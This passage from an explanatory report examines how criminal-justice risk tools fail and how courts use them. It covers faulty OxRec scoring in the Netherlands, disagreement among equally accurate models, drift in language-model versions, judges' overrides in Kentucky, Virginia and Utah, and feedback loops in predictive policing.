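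This could change the result a lot. Suppose the category was wrong for 24% of the combinations with long prison stays and 12% of the others. The overall error rate would be 21% if long stays made up three quarters of the list, but only about 13% if they made up a tenth of real assessments. The direction of the errors could change too. The inspectorate found that most scores for any reoffending were too low, but the swap made scores too high for people who had not been in prison.

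Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, blames the errors on the local software, which the developers did not help write. In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), he also says the inspectorate overstated the errors' effect. In his team's simulation of 100,000 people, the average difference in predicted risk was about 1%. He expects the missing question on severe mental illness to matter little, because at most 3% of people in comparable groups have such a condition.

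Fazel is right about the swapped formulas and the wrong drug weight. But an average difference can hide large errors in opposite directions. In the inspectorate's results for any reoffending, the typical error was about 5 points, but the average falls to about 2 points if scores that were too high offset scores that were too low. Fazel does not specify in his brief statement which average he used. He also rejects the claim that the tool relies on old Swedish data, because his team adapted it for the Netherlands. That adaptation changed the general level of the scores, but the weights of the individual facts still come from data on Swedish prisoners released by 2009.

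The best way to measure the size of the problem would be to run the answers officers entered through the correct formula. That would show who was put in the wrong category, but not what difference it made in court.

### Why nobody noticed, and what would have caught it

The software always returned a believable percentage. Officers did not see the weights, so they could not tell which answers had raised a score, and they had no second score for the same person to compare it with. The developers had validated the formula on research data, but that validation could not reveal a mistake in software that someone else wrote later. The inspectorate also found that no single person or group was responsible for the tool, and that the services tested the software too little and did not regularly revalidate the tool.

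OxRec's formula was published in a scientific journal, and its percentages appeared in reports to the courts. Anyone with both could have compared them, but publishing a formula does not ensure that anyone will check it. The federal prison tool PATTERN also had scoring errors until outside consultants examined its data and code.

Comparing the software's scores with scores worked out separately from the published formula would have caught the Dutch faults before launch. Testers could have done this with a few invented people, including a prisoner and a suspect with otherwise identical answers. The inspectorate found that the software's percentages were never exactly right, so almost any test case would have revealed a discrepancy.

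Once two years of outcomes were available, analysts could have caught the swap by making separate calibration tables for prisoners and non-prisoners. The AUC within each group would have looked normal, because two formulas that differ only in the general level of risk they predict put people in the same order.

### Neighbourhood score and income

Some critics object to two inputs that the software used as intended. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that one of them, OxRec's neighbourhood score, could stand in for ethnicity, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The probation services replied that the tool has no question about ethnicity, but the neighbourhood score could still act as a proxy for it.

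The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its guidelines, an agency may use such facts only if they make the tool substantially better, no reasonable alternative exists and the benefits outweigh the harm. Nobody had compared OxRec with and without neighbourhood and income. The probation services had argued that the neighbourhood score changes the estimated probability by only 0 to 2% on average. Such a small effect makes serious discrimination from the score less likely, but it also makes using the score hard to justify.

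The government has not accepted that the tool discriminates. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), a record of parliamentary questions and answers, the state secretary for justice says the services will remove a variable only if it leads to unjustified unequal treatment. The state secretary also knows of no one who demonstrably received a heavier punishment because of an algorithm. But this is weak reassurance, because the government also says nobody can now reconstruct how the faulty scores affected officers' advice.

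### The pause

The inspectorate warned the probation services' directors in July 2025. The services corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using the tool until 12 February 2026. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), they could not stop earlier because so many officers first needed new working arrangements. Officers now assess risk without OxRec, with checks such as a review by a colleague.

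The government wants OxRec back in use once it is fixed. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid promises a full check of the software before then, and an update to parliament in the autumn of 2026, in its formal response to the inspectorate, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The tool's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, gives its status as "in development" and notes that the Dutch validation is being repeated.

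The imagined county has good reason to write its fallback plan before it starts, since seven months passed between the warning and the pause. If the language model fails a check, judges should be able to go back to the PSA the next morning.

### When equally accurate tools disagree about a person

OxRec's faulty results could be compared with a right answer. But equally good tools can give the same person different results, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose two tools each misjudge 30 of 100 people. They agree about everyone if they misjudge the same 30, but disagree about 60 people if their errors don't overlap. Both tools are 70% accurate either way, so their accuracy figures don't show how often they disagree.

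*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* measured such disagreement with data from RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. The data cover 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, with 43 facts about each person. The outcome was a return to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. The researchers built 78 simple points tables of similar accuracy, added rules to keep error rates similar between groups, and tested the tables on 1,881 people released in 2019.

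All 78 tables gave the same answer for nearly 70% of these people. Their answers differed for the rest, usually because the person was close to the cutoff. Two tables picked at random gave the same answer for a given person 91% of the time, even though their weights differed considerably.

The tables could have agreed much less often. If each table were wrong about 35% of people and the mistakes were spread evenly, about 27 of the 78 tables would be wrong about any given person and 51 would be right. Then 27 × 51 = 1,377 of the 3,003 possible pairs would disagree about that person, so two random tables would agree only 54% of the time. In Catalonia the tables mostly made the same mistakes. Earlier studies of other data, including the COMPAS records, often found more disagreement, perhaps because their models were built without the extra rules.

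The study proposes giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 tables produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the person facing punishment. The table shows this method's error rates on the 2019 releases and the counts calculated from them.

| Method | People who did not return to prison but were flagged | People who returned but were not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 5% (about 70) | 84% (about 460) |
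| New points tables, one at a time | 43% (about 570) | 17% (about 90) |
| Lowest score from 78 tables | 28% (about 370) | 31% (about 170) |

Compared with using one new table, the policy would needlessly flag about 200 fewer people but miss about 80 more who returned to prison. Whether that trade-off is worth making is a political choice. A prison service that replaced the present RisCanvi with the whole new package would make a different trade-off, because it would needlessly flag five times as many people but miss far fewer who returned to prison.

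Another reason to be cautious about the policy's good results is that about 55% of the people in the training data had returned to prison, compared with 29% of those in the test. This is partly because researchers could already identify recently released people who had returned, but could not yet know who would stay out for five years. Tables trained on such data will tend to flag too many people, so taking the lowest score may work well partly because it corrects that tendency. Calibrated tables might gain less. The policy also becomes more lenient as the number of tables grows, so whoever chooses that number is setting part of the cutoff.

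Each prisoner's score would still come from one readable table, but not always the same table. Someone who completed a course might see no improvement in their score at the next assessment if a new set of tables gave that course less weight.

### What can change in a language model

A points table changes only when someone edits it. With a language model, the county has to watch at least five things.

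A supplier's new version of a model can be better on average but worse at a particular task. In Zhang and Coston's tests, newer models did better overall, but two of the newer Claude models differed widely on the same child-welfare request. A supplier that switches models to save money could therefore change the results a great deal.

Cruz et al. and Mallari et al. found that changing the answer format or adding a warning against discrimination can greatly change a model's predictions. If a clerk adds even one well-intentioned sentence to the prompt, earlier test results may no longer apply.

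Lowe and colleagues found that models' choices depended partly on who was listed first, and so did Vohra and Ravikiran. Both studies changed the order of people, not of documents within a file, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a police report should come before or after the interview notes. The county can test the effect of document order by shuffling the documents in its own files.

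Some of the inconsistency that Hu and colleagues recorded in models' sentencing decisions may have been random, whereas the pilot study comparing AI and human judges found that models were consistent across repeated runs. The amount of random variation seems to depend on the model and the task, so the county has to measure it.

If one model summarises the file and another scores the summary, the score can't reflect anything the first model left out. In the version of the car-theft example where the defendant had never heard of his open shoplifting case and nobody had served the warrant, the PSA gives him a new-arrest score of 3. If a summary mentioned the open case but omitted those facts, a clerk would count the case as pending and give him a 5. Every statement in that summary could be true, so someone checking it only for false statements would miss the problem.

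### Random variation near a cutoff

Random variation matters most for people close to a cutoff, the same people about whom the Catalan tables disagreed. Suppose the county flags anyone at 35% or above, and a model's answers about the same file have a standard deviation of 4 points. A defendant for whom the model's answers average 25% would almost never be flagged, while one for whom they average 33% would be flagged in about 31% of runs.

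If staff submitted his file five times, there would be an 84% chance that at least one answer was above the cutoff. Anyone who could keep resubmitting the file of a defendant like him could get almost any result they wanted. The county should fix the number of runs in advance and keep every answer. Averaging nine runs would reduce his chance of a flag to about 7%, if the errors are independent across runs. Averaging would not correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

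The county could also apply the Catalan policy and use the lowest answer. For this defendant, the lowest of five runs would average about 28%, and the lowest of 20 would be below 26%. The number of runs would become a hidden policy choice, as with the 78 tables.

### When many agencies use the same model

Perfect consistency can also be dangerous, because a shared tool makes the same errors everywhere. Suppose a court, a jail and a probation office each wrongly rate 20% of 1,000 people as high risk. The table compares using three tools with unrelated errors to sharing one tool.

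| | Three tools with unrelated errors | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Total wrong ratings | 600 | 600 |
| People wrongly rated at least once | 488 | 200 |
| People wrongly rated by all three | 8 | 200 |

The shared tool misjudges fewer people, but those it misjudges have no second chance at a correct prediction. Each agency's accuracy would be the same in both columns. Real tools fall between these two cases because they rely on many of the same arrest records.

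All three Dutch probation organisations used the faulty OxRec calculation, so a person who moved from one to another would have received the same wrong score. One correction could also fix the problem for all three, which is the main advantage of sharing a tool.

Tools from different suppliers may still make many of the same errors. The 78 Catalan tables used different weights but mostly misjudged the same people. Törnberg found a link between dialect and perceived anger in every language model he tested, so a second model might not help a defendant affected by it. But models don't share every error, since the audit of emergency police dispatch found biases that varied between them.

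The county needs to know outcomes to tell whether two models share errors, because models can also agree when both are right. Suppose models A and B each misjudge 20 of 100 people, including 12 whom both misjudge. B is then wrong in 60% of the cases where A is wrong, three times its overall rate of 20%. If the errors were unrelated, B would be wrong in only about 20% of those cases, so the two would share about four errors.

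Agencies should run this comparison before they treat a second model as a second opinion. They should also avoid passing one agency's score to the next as a fact, because even an independent model may then repeat the first model's mistake.

### Freezing the version and rerunning the tests

The county should first write down everything that can affect the score: the exact model version, its instructions and settings, the order of documents, any summarising step, the local correction to the probabilities and the cutoff. The contract should forbid the supplier from changing any of these without notice, and require it to keep the old version available until the county has tested the new one. If the supplier can't promise that, the county could run a model on its own computers, though it would need staff to maintain it.

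It then needs two fixed sets of test files. The first is a random sample of, say, 200 past bail files, so that it resembles the people the court sees. A sample picked for variety would have the same problem as the inspectorate's list of combinations, because its error rate would not apply to real defendants. The second is a set of invented files with known answers, containing details such as an unserved warrant, a misspelt name or a conviction that belongs to someone else. These test whether the system has read the facts correctly. The supplier should not see either set.

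Staff should submit the files through the same screens that clerks use, because OxRec's faults were in the software around the formula. They should first run each file several times to measure the normal variation, then rerun a few files every week and the full set every few months and after any change, however small. An unannounced update with a large effect would then show up within days.

The most useful result is the number of people who cross the cutoff. Here is an invented comparison for 200 files.

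| | Same version, run twice | Old version and new version |
|---|---|---|
| Moved above the cutoff | 5 | 19 |
| Moved below the cutoff | 5 | 3 |
| Total who changed category | 10 (5%) | 22 (11%) |
| Average change in score | 0 points | +1 point |

The average change was only 1 point, but the update more than doubled the number of people who changed category. Of those, 19 moved up and 3 moved down. If the new version had only added noise, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. In a county with 3,000 bail hearings a year, the same rates would move about 240 more people above the cutoff than below it each year.

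The county should decide in advance how many category changes it will accept beyond normal variation. If an update exceeds that number, the county keeps using the old version until it has repeated the ranking, calibration and group tests on the new one, which may turn out to be better. Even if none of the 200 files changes category, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1.5%.

For real cases, the county should save the exact file the model read, every answer it gave and the model's version. If someone later finds a fault, staff can identify the people it affected and tell the court.

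A frozen version can still become inaccurate. OxRec's formula and its errors stayed in place for years while the people it assessed changed. A frozen model still needs new outcome data, and the county should set a date after which judges stop seeing its scores unless someone has tested it again.

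## Measuring what judges and officers do with the score

A score can pass every earlier check and still make no difference in court. To have an effect, it has to change judges' decisions, and those decisions have to change what happens to defendants. Unlike the judges in the New York simulation, real judges follow risk tools selectively. Field studies also show that arrests may not fall even when decisions change.

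### How often judges depart from the advice

A federal judge found that bail judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*. An override rate can't show whether the advice had any effect, because nobody knows what the judges would have decided without it. Researchers can find out with a randomized trial that hides the advice from judges in half of cases.

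Dane County, Wisconsin, ran such a trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff numbered the cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random which cases got the PSA, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In half the cases, the judge saw the scores and an overall recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature. In every case, the judge had the arresting officer's sworn account and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

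A newer trial covers four counties in Utah, where judges make the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 people's first arrests during that trial. The table, calculated from both trials' figures, shows how often judges decided against the tool's recommendation.

| What the tool recommended | Dane County, advice hidden | Dane County, advice shown | Utah, advice hidden | Utah, advice shown |
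|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Cash bail or stricter | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |
| All cases | 30% | 24% | 58% | 52% |

When judges and the tool disagreed, the tool's recommendations were usually harsher than the judges' decisions in Dane County, but much more lenient in Utah. Each place has its own rules for turning PSA scores into a recommendation, so the same scores can produce a strict recommendation in one county and a lenient one in another. Yet in both places, showing judges the recommendation raised agreement by only about six percentage points.

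Dane County's judges agreed with the tool in 76% of the cases where they saw its advice and in 70% of the cases where they didn't. Counting only how often they agreed after seeing the advice would therefore overstate its influence.

### Cover for a release that goes wrong

A recommendation can affect judges even when it gives them no new information about risk. In Kentucky, court officers were already telling judges over the phone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. A law that took effect in June 2011 kept the same scoring but made release without money bail the recommendation for everyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation applied to 90% of cases, while judges had been ordering such release in only 32%. Judges who disagreed only had to give a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

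*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. High-risk defendants had no recommendation before or after the law, so they served as the comparison group. Release without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points for all other defendants, relative to this group.

Albright thinks the recommendation made judges less likely to be blamed for mistakes. If a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime, the judge could say that the legislature had recommended release. But the law also made judges consider the risk level, which some may not have done before, and that could also explain the change. So Albright looked separately at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, yet their rate of release without money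 bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is good evidence that a recommendation does more than inform judges about risk, though it doesn't prove that they were thinking about blame.

Virginia judges interviewed for *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) described a similar pressure. A judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s, and for sex offences a high score could only raise the recommended maximum. Even so, sentences for these offences fell overall, possibly because a low score gave judges enough protection to be lenient.

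The same pressure can make judges harsher. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed six people. The calls came partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. A "high risk" label in a defendant's file exposes a judge who releases that defendant to more blame, even if the label is wrong.

The effect of a recommendation may also wear off. In an earlier study of the Kentucky law, Megan Stevenson found that pretrial release rose briefly and then fell back. She measured who got out of jail, while Albright measured what judges ordered. The two can differ because a defendant who owes no bail on one charge may still be in jail on another.

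### Uneven overrides and race

Kentucky's recommendation depended only on the score, but it helped white defendants more. It raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups had similar rates among people at low or moderate risk. Afterwards, their rates were about 10 points apart, even though all of these people had the same recommendation.

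Most of this gap came from differences between judges. When Albright accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the law, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants changed their decisions less. Albright suggests that a recommendation may offer judges less political protection in racially mixed places. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants is no longer significant after accounting for whether the county is rural, so something else about cities could be responsible.

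Suppose a tool recommends release for 900 white and 100 Black defendants who appear before one judge, and the judge follows the recommendation 80% of the time for both groups. Another judge sees 500 of each with the same recommendation and follows it 40% of the time for both. Overall, 66% of the white defendants are released but only 47% of the Black defendants are. A county that checked each judge separately would find no disparity.

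Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that Virginia's tool changed racial disparities across the state, though their estimates can't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, but some of the disparity came from judges there being more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

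### Youth, and overrides that improve on the score

Virginia's tool for nonviolent felonies was meant to identify low-risk people who could avoid jail or prison. It did influence sentencing. People who scored just low enough to be recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people who scored just too high, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended.

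Many overrides concerned age. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people seem less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how the tool changed sentences for young defendants relative to older ones, then simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed it.

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | As judges used the tool | If judges had always followed it |
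|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

Overrides therefore spared young people most of the extra punishment. Someone who judged these decisions only by later arrests would count many of them as mistakes, but a judge who spares a 19-year-old may know the risk and also care about something else. For this reason, Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research probably overestimated how often judges mispredict. In the later, published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

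Other overrides seem to improve predictions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and co-authors of 62 bail judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address does little to predict whether someone will get into trouble before trial. The sample is small, but the results suggest an override helps when the judge has a useful fact the tool lacks.

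So the county should ask for a short reason whenever a judge departs from the advice. "He is 19" reflects a value judgment, "the hospital confirmed his stay" adds a fact, and "he seemed evasive" may be noise. A high override rate could mean that judges are correcting the tool or ignoring it, and the reasons help distinguish the two.

### Louisiana's rule without overrides

In Louisiana, a risk score alone can bar a prisoner from parole, as ProPublica reported in 2025. This prevents inconsistent overrides, but it also leaves a parole board no chance to notice that a score is misleading.

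In the Virginia simulation, following the tool strictly would have nearly quadrupled its effect on young defendants' chances of being locked up, which gives some idea of what a binding score can do. Scoring errors like those in PATTERN would also matter more under a rule that turns the score directly into a refusal, because people with wrong scores would lose the chance that a decision-maker might disagree with the tool, as some might have under advisory use.

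A rule like this also makes the tool harder to evaluate. If nobody above the cutoff gets parole, the state can't observe how those people would have done on parole. It would have to rely on data about people released when their sentences expire, who may be older and usually have less supervision.

### When decisions change but outcomes don't

In Virginia, the nonviolent tool shifted jail and prison terms from people with low scores to people with high scores, while the overall incarceration rate stayed the same. If judges had learned something useful from the scores, recidivism should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. They also found that prison reduced reoffending among high-risk people for up to seven years after sentencing, so harmful effects of prison don't explain the result. Judges used the scores less over time, perhaps because they didn't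 find them helpful.

The final results from Dane County are similar. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, release on a signature fell from 58% to 45% when judges saw the PSA, and cash bail of $500 or less mostly replaced it. But police rearrested 28% of defendants before their cases ended when judges had seen the PSA and 27% when they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed hearings, violent arrests, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

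Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely explanations. The PSA didn't sort people well in Dane County, where those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only somewhat more often than those with low scores. Bail itself also seemed to make little difference, so even a perfect forecast couldn't have helped much. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would stay out of trouble with low cash bail but not with a signature bond. If that share also held among people with a score of 5, moving 13 more of every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail would prevent fewer than one arrest.

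Imai and colleagues propose a different kind of score to deal with this problem. They divide defendants into four groups:

- **Safe:** no new arrest, with or without cash bail.
- **Preventable:** a new arrest only if the judge doesn't set cash bail.
- **Hopeless:** a new arrest either way.
- **Backlash:** a new arrest only if the judge sets cash bail, perhaps because jail cost the person a job.

An ordinary risk score is high for both the preventable and the hopeless groups, but cash bail prevents arrests only in the preventable group. A triage score, as Imai and colleagues call it, would estimate how likely a person is to belong to each group. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail, so the researchers assume they have accounted for everything that influenced the judges. That is more believable in Utah than in most places because the judges decided from files that the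 researchers also obtained. The researchers used an open language model to convert the officers' written accounts in those files into data for the analysis.

They don't yet offer a triage score that a court could use. The county can still act on the idea by checking whether text reminders, supervision or cash bail change outcomes before it pays for a better forecast of who needs these measures.

### Evidence of benefits

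The Utah trial gives one reason for optimism. Judges released 18% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't see the PSA and 24% when they did. Combining the published figures gives overall rearrest rates of about 16% without the PSA and 17% with it, a difference of 0.8 points with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. So the PSA led to more releases without cash bail and no detectable rise in rearrests. Someone who thinks cash bail does serious harm could reasonably call that a success, though a county that had hoped to reduce crime would be disappointed.

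Observational studies tend to report larger gains. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a meta-analysis by Viljoen and co-authors, which pooled 22 such studies and found odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for recidivism. If 40% of people would go to jail without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 means that about 30% would with one. If 30% would reoffend without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.85 means that about 27% would with one. Those reductions would be valuable, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and co-authors rate the evidence as weak.

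Arnold Ventures, which funds the PSA, also says that after an Ohio county adopted the tool, release without bail rose from 14% to almost 28%, while pretrial crime fell and more people came to court. *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014), which the foundation published under its earlier name, LJAF, estimated a 10–15% drop in pretrial crime in Kentucky. Stevenson later found that the switch to the PSA there had essentially no effect.

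Before-and-after comparisons can't separate a tool's effect from the effects of other changes. Courts often adopt a tool as part of a wider reform, and crime may already be falling. LJAF also made its estimate while some cases were still open, so more arrests could have followed. The imagined county should treat such figures as a reason to run a trial rather than as a forecast of its own gains.

### What a written recommendation adds

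The tools in Kentucky, Virginia, Dane County and Utah produced scores, risk levels or standard recommendations, and none of these field studies gave judges a paragraph written by a language model. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model as a replacement for the judge on the Dane County cases, and it classified defendants less accurately than the judge did. Newer models might do better, but that test can't show what a judge would do after reading a model's reasons.

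Laboratory evidence on deference is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing a score. But in the trial by Anthropic's researchers, causal-inference practitioners usually went along with their AI agent. They worked closely with it and either option was defensible, so they may have had less reason to resist than a judge would. Like judges, though, they were professionals making choices within their own expertise.

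Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that frequent overrides and declining use should ease fears of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. Their argument is fair for risk scores, but a written recommendation could affect judges in ways a score does not.

A language model could protect judges from blame much better than Kentucky's recommendation did. That recommendation was the same for every low- or moderate-risk defendant, whereas a language model can write reasons specific to one defendant, which a judge could paste into an order. A legal requirement to keep a human decision-maker wouldn't prevent this, since the judge would still sign the order.

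A written recommendation also makes it harder for a judge to know what to adjust for. A judge who sees a PSA score knows which nine facts went into it, so she can allow for a hospital letter that explains a missed hearing. If a language model has already lowered its estimate from 40% to 30% because of the letter, a judge who takes off another 10 points counts the letter twice and ends up at 20%. If she assumes that the model allowed for the letter when it didn't, her estimate will be too high. The model's explanation may not show whether it allowed for the letter, because GPT-5's reasons in the parole study did not reliably explain its predictions.

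Agreement between the judge and the model can be misleading too. Both rely on the same police report, so if the officer wrongly wrote that the defendant "fled", the judge may think he is likely to miss court and the model may give him a high risk score. The judge may then treat the score as independent confirmation, even though both assessments rest on one officer's word.

Finally, a good summary makes it tempting to skip the file. *What do I not know?* (2026), an article about AI and critical thinking in criminal justice, argues that good risk assessment depends on practitioners' critical thinking and professional curiosity, which the pressures of the job already limit. An officer who has to write her own account of a case may notice that nobody asked where the defendant will live, but she has less reason to notice if she reads an account that already looks complete. This seems plausible,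 but the county would need an experiment to know whether its own judges and officers behave this way.

### A trial the county could run

Written guidance such as *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) can help the county plan. It presents three hypothetical uses of AI that a US task force worked through for agencies, including one in prison classification. But the county can't use hypothetical cases to predict how often its judges will follow a persuasive paragraph.

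The county has about 3,000 bail hearings a year, so it could randomly assign defendants to three groups of about 1,000. For the first group, judges would see the PSA, as they do now. For the second, they would also see the language model's probability, corrected with local outcomes and printed in a fixed sentence. For the third, they would see all of that and the model's paragraph of reasons. Comparing the second and third groups would show what the paragraph adds. Each defendant should stay in the same group if police arrest him again, as in the Utah trial.

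In all three groups, the judge would read the file, then enter a provisional decision and an estimated chance of rearrest before seeing any advice. The judge would then enter a final decision and give a reason for any override. Comparing the two decisions would show which ones changed after the judge saw the advice, and in which direction. Writing down a view first may also make judges less willing to change it, so the results would apply only to a court that kept this step. The step is probably worth keeping, because it requires judges to form their own view before they see the model's advice.

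Random assignment also gets around part of the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the fact that two randomly chosen groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Call that number N. Any of them whom judges didn't release were jailed needlessly:

needlessly jailed = N − (released and not rearrested)

Nobody knows N, but it cancels out when the county subtracts one group's figure from the other's. Here are invented results for two of the groups.

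| | PSA only | PSA, probability and paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 600 | 620 |
| Released and rearrested | 120 | 110 |
| Released and not rearrested | 480 | 510 |
| Needlessly jailed | N − 480 | N − 510 |

With the paragraph, judges jailed 30 fewer people needlessly per 1,000 defendants and released 10 fewer people whom police later arrested. That is 40 fewer mistakes, a total the county could calculate without guessing what any particular jailed person would have done. The total counts both kinds of mistake equally, so the county should also apply the weights in its written policy.

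The method assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. A defendant might behave differently after hearing in court that a computer predicted he would reoffend. The county shouldn't hide the advice from him to protect the experiment, but it should record when judges read it aloud.

One year of hearings would give only rough answers. The margin of error on those 40 mistakes is about 60, so the apparent improvement could be chance. The county could detect a change in the release rate as large as Kentucky's, because the margin of error on that rate is about 4 points. Violent arrests are again too rare to show a clear change. With about 22 expected in each group, even a fall to 12 could be chance.

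The trial could also easily miss racial differences in the effect. If a third of defendants belong to group A and the rest to group B, the margin of error on the difference between the advice's effects on the two groups' release rates is about 9 points. Albright measured an 8-point gap in Kentucky using more than 130,000 cases. The county should still publish its estimate and margin of error, broken down by judge, and combine its results with those of other counties that run the same trial.

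Judges could also carry what they learn from one group to another. A judge who has read several hundred paragraphs that stress unstable housing may start to look for it in files that come without a paragraph. This would make the groups more alike and the advice seem less effective than it was. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and Dane County data to study how judges' responses to a tool can bias a trial's estimates. The county can look for carry-over by comparing decisions in the PSA-only group with those from the year before the trial.

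A separate mock hearing could test whether a written explanation helps judges and pretrial officers notice errors in the model's output. They would review closed files, because the county can't ethically put false statements into live cases. In some files, the output would include a planted error, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else. Half of the participants would see only the wrong probability that resulted, and half would also see a fluent paragraph that mentioned the conviction. If fewer people in the second group noticed the error, the paragraph would be making them less careful, and if more did, it would be helping them check the tool.

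The trial should run for at least two years, with results plotted by month. Stevenson found that release rates in Kentucky rose at first and then fell back, and that Virginia's judges used their scores less over time. Reliance on a language model could decline in the same way, or it could grow as judges get used to having the reasons written for them.

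## Looking for feedback loops in policing and in written records

A prediction can change the records that a county later uses to evaluate it. Suppose judges order weekly drug tests for defendants with high scores. Officers will catch more of those defendants breaking the rules, so the scores will look more accurate than they are. Researchers have studied such feedback loops mainly in software used to decide where police patrol. Language models could create a similar loop in written records, because people now use them to help write notes that may become input for other models.

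### How PredPol chooses where to send patrols

PredPol forecasts crime from the type, place and time of past offences. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that police in Los Angeles tested. It divided the city into boxes 150 metres square and estimated a crime rate for each one, using a formula adapted from research on earthquake aftershocks:

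λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in box n at time t, and μₙ is the box's long-term rate, based on the past 365 days. The sum runs over earlier crimes in the box, which occurred at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the forecast by an amount that fades over time. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime leads to in the model, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. If θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary adds 0.03 crimes a day to the forecast at first and half as much a week later. For every shift, the software gave officers a map marking the 20 boxes with the highest expected rates.

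The formula uses recorded crimes, regardless of how the police learned of them. If officers go to the boxes marked on the map and record more offences there, those records raise the next forecast for the same boxes.

### Two areas with equal crime

Suppose two areas have the same amount of crime, but police records list 55 offences in area A and 45 in area B. The police have one patrol a day, which records one offence wherever it goes, and nobody else reports anything. If the patrol always goes to the area with more recorded offences, it goes to area A every day.

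| Days since the start | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| 10 | 65 | 45 | 59% |
| 100 | 155 | 45 | 78% |
| 365 | 420 | 45 | 90% |

Area B still has as much crime as area A, but no officer has been there to record it. An analyst who checked the forecasts against the new records would find that they matched every day.

The result depends on the rule for assigning patrols. If the police sent the patrol to each area in proportion to its record, A would get 55% of the visits and, on average, 55% of the new entries. The original error would not grow on average, but the new data would not correct it either.

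### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the proportional rule using an urn of coloured balls, one for each recorded offence. Each day someone draws a ball, and its colour determines which area the officer visits. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

When the two areas have equal crime, A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting record counts. With 55 and 45 records, the share will usually settle between about 45% and 65%. With only 3 and 2 records, it could settle anywhere from about 19% to 93%. A few chance entries at the start can therefore permanently set the pattern of patrols.

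The model eventually sends every patrol to the area with more crime, even if the difference is small. Suppose officers find a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. If B gets half the patrols, it accounts for 52.4% of new records. That raises its share of patrols, which raises its share of records again. At 60% of patrols, B accounts for 62% of new records, so its share keeps growing.

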